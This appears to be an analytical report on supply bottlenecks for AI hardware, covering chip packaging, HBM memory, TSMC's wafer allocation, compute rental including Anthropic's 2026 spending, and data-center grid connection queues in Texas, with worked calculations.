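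Moving a chip to Intel's EMIB packaging takes time because the designer has to lay out and test the package again. TSMC issues specifications for a new package six quarters before mass production, according to Wallstreetcn, and preparing a package for Intel probably takes about as long. A company that already has an EMIB design can shift orders sooner, but other companies can use Intel to relieve a shortage only if they foresee it about a year and a half ahead.

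### Why larger packages use up the new capacity

The number of AI chips that a packaging line can finish depends on three quantities:

chips per month = wafers per month × packages per wafer × yield

Yield is the share of packages that pass the final test. He Jun put it above 98% for large packages that TSMC makes for several AI customers, so better yields cannot add much supply. Packages per wafer have been falling because interposers are getting larger. WikiChip's *Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS)* reports that the largest interposer grew from about 1,070 square millimeters in 2012 to 2,500 in 2022, roughly the size used in Nvidia's H100 generation. Rubin's interposer is about 4,700 square millimeters.

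Suppose a company can process 100,000 wafers a month, each 300 millimeters across, and cuts them into squares along a straight grid. A wafer holds 21 squares of 2,500 square millimeters but only nine of 4,700. With a yield of 98%, the two sizes give:

100,000 × 21 × 0.98 = 2.06 million smaller chips a month

100,000 × 9 × 0.98 = 0.88 million larger chips a month

The larger package takes 88% more area and cuts output by 57%. Output falls by more than the extra area alone would cause because large squares leave more unused space at the edge of a round wafer. To package as many chips as before, the company would need about 233,000 wafers a month, more than double its capacity. Real interposers are not all square, so the exact counts differ, but larger packages still reduce output.

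Counting chips overstates the loss. The H100 has one processor die and Rubin has two, so the number of processor dies in this example falls by only 14%, from 2.06 million to 1.76 million. Each Rubin chip also carries far more memory. Packaging capacity in wafers is therefore a poor guide to the number of chips and a somewhat better guide to their total computing power.

Packages will keep growing. According to 张, Wei said in October that TSMC was producing packages five times the reticle limit and developing others nine and 14 times the limit. The largest would cover about 11,500 square millimeters. A wafer has enough area for six of them, but only two fit if they are square and laid out in a straight grid. This is one reason TSMC is developing CoPoS, which replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel. A square panel as wide as a wafer would hold four. TSMC aims to begin pilot production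 in mid-2027, and TrendForce expects mass production between 2028 and 2029, so panels will not relieve the present shortage.

### Substrates and the remaining shortage

A larger interposer needs a larger substrate, a board built up in layers separated by an insulating film called ABF. Substrate makers are also short of capacity. He Jun expected the shortage of ABF substrates over the next few years to be second only to that of memory.

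Customers have begun to buy substrates from several makers, but substrates from different makers behave differently under heat and mechanical stress, so TSMC finds it harder to assemble them consistently. Packages more than three times the reticle limit also need components of the quality that carmakers demand, He Jun said, because otherwise too many packages would fail. A new supplier with substrates to sell may still need time to meet that standard. Nvidia is reportedly still developing a method called CoWoP that would remove the substrate by attaching the chips and interposer directly to the circuit board.

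TSMC's Wei said in July 2026 that packaging capacity was limiting customers' growth, while He Jun, also of TSMC, said in August that supply was very close to demand. Both may be right. The June estimates put the gap between supply and demand at about 20%, narrowing to about 10% by the end of the year. A 10% gap seems small to someone who has seen capacity double every year, but customers who cannot get their chips packaged still lose sales. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) still listed CoWoS among the products in short supply.

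### How manufacturers make HBM

HBM uses the same kind of memory cells as DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. A manufacturer makes DRAM dies on a wafer, with copper wires running vertically through each one, then thins the dies and stacks them on a base die that connects them to the outside. An HBM4 stack has 12 or 16 layers of memory. If each die holds 3 gigabytes, a 12-layer stack holds 36 gigabytes, and Nvidia's B300 needs eight such stacks, or 96 memory dies, for its 288 gigabytes.

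Each additional layer adds a chance of failure, and one bad connection can spoil a whole stack. If 99% of layers bond correctly, about 89% of 12-layer stacks and 85% of 16-layer stacks work. Each failed stack also wastes the good dies inside it.

Micron has told investors that HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as ordinary memory to produce the same number of bits. At that ratio, a company that moves wafers from ordinary memory to HBM gives up about three gigabytes of ordinary memory for each gigabyte of HBM it gains. HBM needs more area partly because some dies are lost in stacking, and partly because the vertical wires and the circuits for the very wide connection take up room on every die. These two effects multiply. In a hypothetical case where an HBM die needs twice the area per bit and a third of the dies are lost by the end of testing, the maker uses 2 ÷ ⅔, or three times,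 as much wafer area per working bit.

A buyer can sometimes increase the usable supply of memory by accepting a lower specification. Nvidia reduced the HBM4 bandwidth it specified for Vera Rubin, its system built around the Rubin chip, by 13% so that more memory would qualify, according to Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026). Such a change doesn't require a new factory, but the finished chips get their data more slowly, and it works only while there are slower memory stacks to accept.

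### Three suppliers with full order books

Buyers now reserve HBM years ahead. Han (2026), in *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply*, reported in August that manufacturers had finished much of their negotiating over 2027. According to 鲍, in *存储三大原厂“2027年产能已提前售罄”*, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron had already allocated all their DRAM and HBM capacity for that year. Large customers were signing three- to five-year contracts, and buyers were paying deposits to secure their share. They typically received only 60–70% of what they wanted.

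On October 28, 2026, SK Hynix warned that the memory shortage could last through 2030. It had long-term agreements covering more than half its capacity for 2027 and 2028 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). The number of customers with such agreements had risen from 10 to 14 in one quarter, according to Nexithon Technologies. Counting demand still under negotiation, the company's DRAM and HBM output is effectively sold out through 2029.

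Customers asked SK Hynix for more than twice as much HBM as it could supply, but that figure probably overstates the shortage. A buyer that needs 100 units and expects to receive 65% of any request has a good reason to ask for 154. TSMC discounts its customers' figures for much the same reason. The signed contracts are better evidence, particularly where customers have paid deposits, although SK Hynix benefits when buyers believe that memory will stay scarce. Even after a jump on the day of the results, the company's shares were just over 50% below their mid-year peak, partly because investors feared that AI spending would slow.

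Contracts like these leave less memory for new buyers than total output suggests. In October, almost half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028 was not yet under a long-term agreement, but other customers were already negotiating for it. A laboratory that suddenly needs more AI chips in 2027 will get the extra memory mainly from another buyer's share. Little will be available even in 2028 unless customers cancel or manufacturers produce more than they now plan.

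### New memory fabs and customers' offers to pay

Memory makers have let their prices rise much further than TSMC has, so memory is a good test of how supply responds to higher prices. SK Hynix's revenue rose 32% between the second and third quarters of 2026. No fab can expand that quickly, so most of the increase must have come from higher prices or a shift to more expensive products. Operating profit reached 83.3 trillion won (about $62 billion), or 80% of revenue.

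SK Hynix's investment has grown more slowly. Ganglani reports that the company planned to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in 2026, up from roughly 30 trillion in 2025. It earned about twice that much in operating profit in the third quarter alone, and it planned to return 100 trillion won to shareholders, though much of that money came from one-off investment gains. The company clearly has the cash to invest more, but memory makers have been through several gluts, and a fab started during a shortage may open after the shortage has ended.

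The next large increases depend on fabs that the companies had announced by early 2026. In January 2026, SK Hynix said it would open the first fab at its new site in Yongin, South Korea, in February 2027, three months ahead of schedule. In December 2025, Micron said its first Idaho fab would produce wafers in mid-2027, slightly earlier than planned. Samsung decided in November 2025 to build a fifth production line at Pyeongtaek and start it in 2028. These dates may have changed since. SK Hynix and Micron brought their dates forward by a few months, much as TSMC did in Arizona.

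A new fab also takes time to supply HBM after it opens. The manufacturer has to install tools and raise the output of good wafers, then stack the dies and get each customer's approval. Some of the wafers will go into ordinary memory, which is also scarce. A fab that opens in early or mid-2027 may therefore add little to the supply of AI chips before 2028.

According to Epoch AI, some customers have tried to speed this up by offering to finance new production lines for SK Hynix and to pay for its extreme ultraviolet machines, which memory makers use for their most advanced DRAM. SK Hynix earns $62 billion in a quarter, so it doesn't need a loan, but it may want someone else to bear the loss if demand collapses and the machines stand idle. A customer who accepts that risk could persuade it to build more, but would still have to wait for the building to be finished and for ASML to deliver the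 machines.

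## Taking a larger share of a fixed output

Even when total production is fixed, an AI company can get more hardware if someone else gets less. A phone maker may give up wafers, a laptop maker may give up memory, or a rival may rent out chips it already has. The gain depends on how much of each input goes to other buyers, and on how readily those buyers give it up or their suppliers redirect it.

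### AI's share of each input

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12% of the wafers from 3- and 5-nanometer processes. They used roughly 400,000 of the 3.2–3.5 million wafers produced, which left about 3 million for phones, PCs and everything else.

Epoch AI's quarterly breakdown puts the four designers' share of CoWoS at only 80–85%. The two figures cover different periods, and the higher one is for 2025 as a whole. Packaging happens about two months before a chip ships, so that year's chips used capacity from about November 2024, when the four designers were taking nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. The lower figure describes supply after TSMC expanded its packaging lines during 2025. The two estimates also make different assumptions about how long before a sale a chip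 uses up each component, so they needn't match exactly.

The larger AI's share already is, the more other buyers have to give up. If AI companies hold a share s of an input whose output is fixed, and want g percent more of it, everyone else must cut their use by:

cut by other buyers = g × s ÷ (1 − s)

The table applies this to a 10% increase for AI. The 2026 and 2027 shares are forecasts that Chiam and colleagues made in March 2026.

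| Input | AI's share | Cut other buyers must make for AI to get 10% more |
|---|---|---|
| 3- and 5-nanometer wafers, 2025 | 12% | 1.4% |
| CoWoS, 2025 as a whole | Over 90% | Over 90% |
| CoWoS, after the 2025 expansion | 80–85% | 40–57% |
| HBM, 2025 | Over 90% | Over 90% |
| 3-nanometer wafers, 2026 | Just under 60% | About 15% |
| 3-nanometer wafers, 2027 | 86% | 61% |

AI chip designers could get more wafers even though the fabs were busy, by outbidding phone and PC makers, who could absorb a 1.4% cut in their wafers. The designers could gain little this way in packaging and memory, because there were almost no other buyers to outbid.

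HBM had other buyers until recently. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped about $1.4 billion of it to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, and that the world market was worth about $7.5 billion that quarter. New US export controls then stopped most of those sales. The four American designers' share jumped in the first quarter of 2025. They used nearly all of the supply in the second half of the year, so AI companies can't get another such increase by displacing other buyers.

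### Less room on the 3-nanometer process

Most AI chips sold in 2025 were made on 5-nanometer processes. In 2026 Nvidia, Google and Amazon were all moving their main products to the 3-nanometer process, which phone and PC makers were already using. Chiam and colleagues expected AI to take just under 60% of 3-nanometer output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Their estimates cover one process, while Epoch AI's 12% covers two, and they include the ordinary processors and network chips in AI data centers, which Epoch AI leaves out. The rise from 12% to 60% therefore exaggerates how quickly AI's share of leading-edge wafers grew.

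Even so, AI companies are running out of room to outbid other buyers. With 86% of TSMC's 3-nanometer output, they could increase their supply by only 16% even if TSMC stopped serving everyone else. Some phone chips are moving to the 2-nanometer process anyway, so part of the shift toward AI was planned and can't be repeated to meet unexpected demand.

The formula for the elasticity facing a single buyer also works for AI companies as a group. Suppose again that total supply has an elasticity of 0.1 and that other buyers cut their purchases by 0.5% when the price rises by 1%. AI companies face an elasticity of 4.5 when they buy 12% of output, 0.5 when they buy 60%, and 0.2 when they buy 86%. Supply to AI can go from elastic to very inelastic within a few years as their share grows, even if fabs can expand as quickly as before.

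### Moving phone wafers to AI

Chiam and colleagues expected phones to use 437,000 three-nanometer wafers in 2026. They worked out how many AI chips TSMC could make if some of that capacity went to either Nvidia's Rubin or Google's seventh-generation TPU.

| Phone wafers moved to AI | Number of wafers | If all went to Rubin | If all went to the TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 22,000 | About 0.1 million chips | About 0.3 million chips |
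| 25% | About 109,000 | About 0.7 million chips | About 1.5 million chips |

The larger case works out to six or seven Rubins per wafer, which is surprisingly few because a wafer has room for roughly 30 pairs of dies, even at the largest size a lithography machine can print. Defects account for some of the difference, and the estimate may also set aside wafers for the other 3-nanometer chips in a Rubin system. If it doesn't, the gain from each phone wafer could be much larger.

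Phone makers might give up wafers without being outbid for them. As of March, Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek had placed orders assuming that phone sales would grow slightly. But memory had become so expensive that Chiam and colleagues saw early signs of sales falling by more than 10%. AI companies' demand for memory would then free wafers for AI chips by raising memory prices and making phones harder to sell.

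TSMC's results don't show a collapse in phone orders. TSMC reported in July that its smartphone revenue fell by 4% in the second quarter, and it rose by 10% in the third, according to 张's transcript of the October call. Revenue is an imperfect guide to phone orders because phone makers launch new models in the autumn, and a move to more expensive 2-nanometer chips could raise TSMC's phone revenue while phones use fewer 3-nanometer wafers.

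Even when a phone maker agrees to give up wafers, AI companies have to wait. TSMC can't turn a half-finished phone wafer into AI chips, so it has to start a new one, which spends about three months in the fab. Epoch AI assumes another ten weeks pass between finishing the wafer and selling the chips. If TSMC starts an AI wafer instead of a phone wafer in early January, the chips reach buyers around mid-June.

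### Moving consumer memory to AI

Chiam and colleagues did a similar calculation for memory and found that a 25% fall in consumer device sales would free memory equal to nearly 80% of all HBM demand in 2026. That comparison is in bits, which overstates the gain because HBM needs about three times the wafer area per bit. They expected the ratio to approach four with HBM4. The last column of the table allows for this.

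| Fall in consumer shipments | Ordinary memory freed | Share of 2026 DRAM demand | HBM the same wafers could make, as a share of 2026 HBM demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 billion gigabytes | About 3% | 8–11% |
| 25% | 3.5 billion gigabytes | About 7% | 20–27% |
| 50% | 6.9 billion gigabytes | About 14% | 40–53% |

Chiam and colleagues thought a fall of 10–15% was most likely and called a 50% fall extreme. They believed memory makers had already planned for the likely fall. If so, only a deeper one would give AI companies more supply than they already expected.

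AI companies would also have to compete with other buyers for any memory that became available. Servers need more ordinary memory too. Nvidia's new systems carry three times as much of it per main processor as the previous generation. By March, ordinary memory had become so expensive that it earned manufacturers about as much as HBM did at contracted prices, or more. Manufacturers used to have a clear financial reason to move wafers to HBM, but now an HBM customer would probably have to pay more than current contract prices to get them to do it.

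### Why the inputs have to arrive together

If phone makers gave up 25% of their wafers and all of them went to Rubin, the 0.7 million extra chips would need about 200 million gigabytes of HBM, assuming 288 gigabytes each. To make it, memory manufacturers would have to give up about 600 million gigabytes of ordinary memory, which a 4% fall in consumer shipments would free. TSMC would also need to process about 79,000 more CoWoS wafers, assuming nine packages per wafer and a 98% yield. That is more than half a month's output at the total CoWoS capacity forecast for the end of 2026.

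If memory makers provide only enough HBM for 0.2 million chips, the industry can finish only that many. The dies from about 78,000 of the 109,000 wafers go into storage, so phone makers have given up those wafers without any increase in finished AI chips.

TSMC is unlikely to have spare packaging capacity for the extra wafers because, as Chiam and colleagues point out, it has no reason to build more CoWoS capacity than its wafer output can fill. They thought in March that the packaging shortage was easing, but it was still holding back TSMC's customers in July. Extra 3-nanometer wafers that summer might just have had to wait for packaging.

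### How TSMC decides who gets wafers

TSMC doesn't auction scarce wafers to the buyers willing to pay most, as would happen in an ordinary market. On TSMC's July call, Wei ruled out multiplying prices and described the company as a partner that did not want to squeeze its customers out of the market. TSMC's gross margin was 67.7%, and he joked that he was jealous of a memory company's 86%.

By October, TSMC was reportedly planning marked price increases, and Wei said its pricing was flexible and depended on the production site and the technology, according to SETN's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價*. But increases of that kind leave much of the shortage in place. An analyst on the July call assumed that demand for 3-nanometer and newer processes was 30–50% above supply. Wei gave no figure but said the gap was very big. If the analyst was right, TSMC could fill only 67–77% of the demand. Three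 months later, the gap was still large, and customers were raising their requests so often that Wei could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, 郑 (2026) reported in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*.

TSMC therefore has to choose among customers. It plans capacity years ahead around its customers' product roadmaps, so a long-time customer already has a place in the plan. According to 张, Wei said in October that TSMC was sending its own teams to check construction and power at American data centers. A buyer with money but no building ready for the chips could presumably be at a disadvantage.

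Money still matters, but less directly. Chiam and colleagues call TSMC a kingmaker and find that it clearly favored AI companies over consumer electronics in 2026. TSMC earns more from each AI chip because the chips are large and need complex packaging. AI is also by far the main source of TSMC's growth, and AI companies' contracts let it see their demand years ahead. These are reasons to favor AI companies as a group, but they don't help one AI developer get chips before another in the short run.

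TSMC can also move capacity from one AI customer to another. Morgan Stanley expected AMD's share of CoWoS packaging capacity to rise in 2027 and Nvidia's to fall, according to *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026). The bank attributed the change to demand for processors for agentic AI systems, which carry out tasks in many steps. Moving capacity from Nvidia to AMD doesn't change the industry's total packaging capacity.

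Shortages like this one give the supplier more bargaining power. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that supply-chain sources thought TSMC was asserting that power more openly by October. A developer that suddenly wants more chips has little leverage to demand wafers from TSMC, and usually finds it easier to get chips that already exist.

### Renting chips that already exist

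AI developers rent much of their hardware from cloud companies, including neoclouds, which are smaller companies that specialize in AI chips. A developer who rents doesn't have to wait months for chips to be manufactured. If the chips are already running in a data center, the developer also doesn't have to wait for construction or a grid connection, and can start as soon as another user leaves.

In March 2026 few users were leaving. Chiam and colleagues asked every neocloud they knew for a small cluster and found everything already taken. The on-demand price of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, was still rising even though they were almost two generations old. Old chips normally get cheaper to rent as better ones arrive. The rising price means that new chips weren't arriving fast enough to meet demand, so developers were bidding for those already installed.

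A bigger buyer could still get capacity by paying more. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed its third-quarter costs in a securities filing on November 2, 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company used $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term commitments that quarter. Anthropic wrote that this "currently costs significantly more" than comparable computing power under its multi-year contracts, but did not say how much more.

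Anthropic spent about $9.9 billion in total on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter (吕, 2026, *Anthropic更新招股书*). That is more than it spent in the first half of the year, which works out to $8.9 billion. Short-term contracts probably made up about half of the third-quarter total. Because these contracts cost more, Anthropic's computing power grew by less than its spending.

Anthropic could afford the premium it paid for speed, but its profits suffered. It went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, which it attributed mainly to the short-term contracts, along with $2.0 billion in charges for a donation program. Excluding stock-based pay and the donation charges, its operating margin fell from 19% to 15%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. By that measure,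 the company was still profitable, with revenue of $17.0 billion.

Anthropic plans to replace the short-term contracts with cheaper long-term capacity, including its own dedicated infrastructure. It has committed to spend about $895 billion, almost all of it on computing and infrastructure. Only about $70 billion of that falls due in the 12 months from October 2026, and about $448 billion by the end of 2030, according to 吕. About $214 billion comes with termination rights or with conditions, such as a partner finding financing or finishing a facility. Anthropic warned that if financing becomes unavailable, some of this capacity could arrive late, shrink or cost more. So even a developer with very large contracts has to look elsewhere if it wants more chips next quarter than it has already arranged.

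### Buying from a rival

Some of the spare capacity belongs to competitors. Anthropic pays SpaceX, whose xAI division develops competing models, $15 billion a year for computing power, according to WIRED's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*. The deal gives it access to chips in SpaceX's Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 data centers. By contrast, Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* describes agreements for new capacity, with Amazon for up to five gigawatts and with Google and Broadcom for another five.

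SpaceX has said it has enough capacity left to train and run its own models, and that it expects to sign more contracts of this kind. A company may have chips to spare because it built ahead of its own needs, or because a rival can earn more from them. In either case, the chips can move to the developer that values them most without any increase in production.

According to PitchBook (2026), either side can end the contract under a 90-day termination clause, and an emergency move to other data centers would cost Anthropic an estimated $3–5 billion. If Anthropic counts the contract as short-term because of that clause, a full quarter's payments would make up $3.75 billion of the $5.0 billion it reported.

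The right to cancel makes this supply less dependable just when it is most valuable. If xAI's researchers learned of an idea that made each chip far more useful for training, SpaceX would have a reason to take its chips back, and Anthropic could lose them three months later. If Anthropic alone knew of the idea, SpaceX would have no such reason and would keep collecting rent.

### Moving chips from users to research

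A developer can also reassign chips it already controls. AI developers use some chips for serving, which means running finished models for users, and others for research and training. Most modern AI chips can do both, so a developer that wants to test an idea can take chips from serving without ordering or renting more.

A hypothetical developer has 100,000 chips and uses 60,000 to serve users and 40,000 for research. Moving a tenth of the serving chips to research gives research 6,000 more, an increase of 15%. Moving a third gives it 50% more. The chip supply chain could not provide a comparable increase within a few days or weeks.

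A developer that moves chips from serving users to training or experiments loses sales or slows its service. Chiam and colleagues believed that Anthropic would have grown faster in February 2026 if it had had more computing power, so taking chips away from paying users would have directly reduced its revenue. A developer can avoid some of these losses by using chips at night, when fewer people need them, or by limiting free accounts first. Large training runs need many chips with fast connections between them, but a developer can spread serving over many smaller sites, so chips from those sites are more useful for small experiments.

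### When every developer wants more at once

Anthropic's spending on computing in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.2 times its average for the first two quarters. Over the four and a half months between the midpoints of those periods, the world's stock of AI computing power would have grown to about 1.5 times its size at its 2025 pace. Some of the difference came from higher prices, but Anthropic probably still outgrew the industry, because other companies rented it chips they could have used themselves or offered to someone else.

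Developers can't all take a larger share at once. If they all try to rent more chips in the same month, rents rise and some developers outbid others, but the number of chips stays the same. The AI industry as a whole can take wafers and memory from phones and PCs, but the first extra chips arrive about half a year later, and only if there is enough packaging capacity. If the forecasts are right, few 3-nanometer wafers will be left to take from phones and PCs by 2027.

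Research computing is an exception, because every developer can move chips from serving to research at the same time. This takes computing from users rather than from other developers, so research across the industry can grow quickly even while the stock of chips is fixed. How far it grows depends on how much revenue developers are prepared to lose. A developer whose idea needs more chips for serving must instead rent them from someone who has not found an equally good use for them, which is easier while the idea is still secret.

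## Connecting a data center to the grid

Extra chips need a site with enough electricity to run them. In the United States, a developer who needs several hundred megawatts from the grid for a data center usually applies to the local utility, which checks whether its lines can carry the power. If they can't, someone has to add transformers or lines first, and those often take longer to get than the chips.

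### Separate queues for power plants and data centers

Power plants and data centers wait in separate queues to connect to the grid. A power plant's developer asks the regional grid operator or utility for permission to supply electricity, and joins an interconnection queue. A data center's developer requests permission to draw electricity, usually from the utility that owns the nearby power lines. Many reports mistakenly apply the wait for power plants to data centers.

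The best-known US figures on grid connection queues come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, whose annual survey covers only power plants and storage. *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025) describes the queue at the end of 2024. According to the American Public Power Association, a new edition published in July 2026 found 2,061 gigawatts of plants and storage waiting at the end of 2025, 10% less than a year earlier. The median project that signed a connection agreement in 2025 had applied well over three years before. In the regions with data, the median time from application to operation was more than five years. Of the capacity developers requested between 2000 and 2020, only 13% was running by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75%.

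None of these figures measures how long a data center waits to connect. A power plant needs different studies because it adds power to the grid, and its developer may withdraw because it can't find a buyer for the electricity, a problem data centers don't have. The five-year median also reflects past conditions, since a plant that opened in 2025 after a typical wait applied around 2020, before the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) changed the rules for plants.

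The plant queue affects data centers indirectly, because a region that can't add plants will eventually run short of power for new users. Carbon Direct's *AI Meets the Grid* (2026) found waits of three to four years for plants and storage projects in the parts of Texas and the mid-Atlantic where data centers are growing fastest, though gas plants moved faster.

Data Center Frontier's *Project Stalled* says that data centers and other large users wait more than eight years in some cases to connect in the region run by PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and Washington, DC. It cites no source for this common claim, which probably comes from confusing the two queues. Quartz gives the same figure for power plants, citing an analysis by RMI, a clean-energy research organization. RMI found that the average time in PJM from application to commercial operation, when a plant starts selling power,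 rose from under two years in 2008 to over eight in 2025. Because that average covers power plants, it isn't evidence that data centers wait eight years, though some may.

### A 300-megawatt request, step by step

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, has published a schedule for users that want to draw 75 megawatts or more at one site. Suppose a developer there had a 300-megawatt request ready in July 2026.

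The developer first gives the utility its plans and a dynamic model, which simulates how the site's equipment reacts to sudden changes on the grid. The developer also posts financial security of $50,000 per megawatt, or $15 million in this case (Vegas, 2026, *ERCOT Update*). ERCOT can ask for proof that the project is real, such as land agreements, equipment orders and contracts with the companies that will use the data center.

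Engineers then simulate the grid with the new site connected to find lines that would overload when demand is high or after another line fails. ERCOT planned to begin this study by early September and to tell each developer in spring 2027 how much power the developer's site could have in each year from 2028 to 2032. For example, a 300-megawatt site might get 100 megawatts in 2028 and the other 200 in 2030.

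The study also shows which upgrades the site needs and how much the developer has to pay toward them. ERCOT (2026) planned to give developers until June 2027 to commit their money and prove they control the land. It planned to publish the final transmission plan that fall.

The remaining work is to order equipment, then build a substation and any new lines. ERCOT also has to check the site's effect on grid stability before the site can draw power. According to Billo's *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update* (2026), this check takes place five to eight months before a site first receives power.

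| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Application and study | About nine months in ERCOT's first group |
| Commitment and final transmission plan | About six months more |
| Large transformer | About two and a half years from order to delivery |
| New high-voltage line, if the site needs one | Ten years or more on average, including planning and permits |
| Stability check | Five to eight months before first power |

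Some of these steps can overlap. If the site doesn't need a new line, the transformer takes longest, so when the site opens depends largely on when the transformer is ordered. If the utility orders it when the developer commits in June 2027, it arrives around the end of November 2029. Ordering it at the time of the application, in July 2026, would move delivery to December 2028, eleven months sooner. The buyer would risk owning a transformer for a site that never gets power, but during a shortage the buyer should be able to resell a transformer of a common size.

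Nobody can build a new transmission line until its owner has the permits, so construction can't easily overlap with other steps. The US Department of Energy estimates, according to Quartz, that permits alone typically take more than four years for an interstate line, and sometimes up to 11. The US completed nearly 4,000 miles of high-voltage lines in 2013 and, by the higher of two published counts, fewer than 900 in 2024. Developers in a hurry therefore look for sites that don't need a new long-distance line, and fewer of those sites remain as other developers take them.

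### Transformers and switchgear

A data center's main transformer lowers the voltage from the transmission line to a level the site can use. Wood Mackenzie, an energy research company, found that lead times in the second quarter of 2025 averaged 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for the transformers that power plants use to raise voltage, according to Quartz. Data Center Frontier reports that big transformers typically take 80–120 weeks, and some of the largest take three or four years. Before the pandemic, power-plant transformers took only 30–60 weeks.

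Higher prices have not brought enough new supply of power transformers. They cost 77% more in 2025 than in 2019, yet Wood Mackenzie expected supply to fall 30% short of demand in 2025. Part of the price increase presumably covered more expensive materials and labor, so it overstates how much manufacturers' incentive to expand grew. The shortage persisted even though six years is long enough to build a factory. About 80% of the power transformers US buyers install are imported, so buyers are also exposed to tariffs.

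A site also needs switchgear, the breakers and switches that cut off a faulty circuit before it damages the rest of the system. Data Center Frontier lists high-voltage breakers and transformers among the scarcest items. Because a utility can order both at once, breakers delay a project only when they take longer to arrive than the transformer.

### How much of the Texas queue is real

The most widely quoted figure for large users' requests in Texas, 226 gigawatts, is now far out of date. Wang (2025), in *Texas large load requests up 270% in 2025 on data center growth*, took it from a presentation to ERCOT's board, which gave 225.8 gigawatts, almost three-quarters of it for data centers. Utility Dive reports that an official gave the board a total of more than 233 gigawatts in December 2025. Both figures were right at the time, but by April 2026 Billo told the board that the total was about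 410 gigawatts. It reached 438 gigawatts by early June, and Vegas, ERCOT's chief executive, reported 474 gigawatts for June as a whole.

That is five and a half times the Texas grid's record demand of 85.5 gigawatts, set in August 2023. Nobody expects developers to build all of it. ERCOT officials warned that the headline figure meant much less than it appeared to, according to New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW*. The vast majority of the requests in June had no supporting engineering studies.

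Requests far exceed real projects partly because applying has been cheap. A company that wants one 300-megawatt data center can apply at four sites and build at whichever gets power first, so one project adds 1,200 megawatts to total requests. Landowners and small developers may also apply without a customer, hoping to sell the site once it has a promise of power. Longer expected waits give applicants more reason to apply early and submit more requests, much as chip and memory buyers ask for more than they need during a shortage.

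ERCOT's figures for sites that have connected are far smaller. Its *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026), from March, shows that it had approved 9.0 gigawatts of large users to receive power, but those sites' peak use added up to only 3.9 gigawatts. A new data center fills up gradually and may be waiting for chips, so the gap doesn't prove that the approved sites are speculative. Billo expected another 3.9 gigawatts to connect in the last quarter of 2026. If all those sites connected and drew full power, they would roughly double large users' demand from its March level.

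A new rule in 2026 forced many applicants to show how far they had got. ERCOT decided to study large users in groups, and let a project into the first group, Batch Zero, only if it had a qualifying study and had submitted its dynamic model by July 10. Vegas gave the preliminary result as of July 28:

| Status | Projects | Gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| No qualifying study | 315 | 274 |
| No dynamic model | 47 | 20 |
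| Eligible, with power to be divided after the group study | 127 | 114 |
| Eligible, treatment not yet decided | 49 | 25 |
| Eligible, keeping the capacity from earlier studies | 150 | 65 |

The deadline removed 59% of the power requested in the first group. About 205 gigawatts remained eligible, still 2.4 times the state's record demand. Even if 3.9 gigawatts connected every quarter, Texas would need 13 years to connect all 205.

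### What deposits and group studies change

Deposits discourage requests from people with no real project, but the security Texas requires, $50,000 per megawatt, is small for a developer who has one. Data Center Frontier repeats an industry estimate that a one-month delay costs a 60-megawatt data center $14.2 million, or about $237,000 per megawatt. At that rate, the security equals the cost of about six days' delay. The estimate comes from a marketing white paper and may be too high, but even if the true cost is only a fifth as much, the security equals the cost of about a month's delay. A serious developer could sensibly post it at two or three sites.

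Minimum payments are a stronger test because they continue for years. American Electric Power in Ohio requires data centers above 25 megawatts to pay each month for at least 85% of the power they said they would need, and Dominion, Northern Virginia's main utility, proposed a 14-year commitment, according to CSIS's *From Bottlenecks to Breakthroughs*. After the Ohio rule took effect in 2025, American Electric Power said that data center requests had fallen from about 30 gigawatts to 13. More than half of the requested capacity had come from developers who had no firm project or would not accept the terms.

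Group studies also reduce the need to redo work when developers withdraw or new ones apply. Suppose a substation has 500 megawatts to spare and three developers each want 300. If the utility studies them one at a time, the first project fits and the second needs a new line. If the first developer then withdraws, the second no longer needs the line, and the utility has to redo its work for both remaining projects. ERCOT found that new requests could also invalidate the studies of projects further along, which caused expensive delays. In a group study, engineers see at the start that developers want 900 megawatts and the grid can provide 500, so they can plan a single upgrade and divide the available power until it is ready.

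However, a developer who misses the deadline has to wait for the next group. ERCOT will start taking applications for Batch 1 in summer 2027, so a company that discovered in August 2026 that it needed another Texas data center could not apply for almost a year. Its quickest option might be to buy a project that already had a place in Batch Zero.

An order from Governor Greg Abbott then delayed Batch Zero as well. On August 3, 2026, he directed ERCOT to verify data center projects before moving any of them forward, according to ERCOT's *Update Regarding Batch Zero Timelines and Processes* (2026). ERCOT had planned to classify the projects by August 7. It issued conditional classifications on September 3, according to Baker Botts' *ERCOT Batch Zero* (2026). It aimed to finish the governor's audit by December, according to Walton's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by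 December* (2026). At the start of December, ERCOT's *Large Load Integration* page still listed the forms that applicants had to complete before receiving final classifications. The allocations due in spring 2027 may therefore come late.

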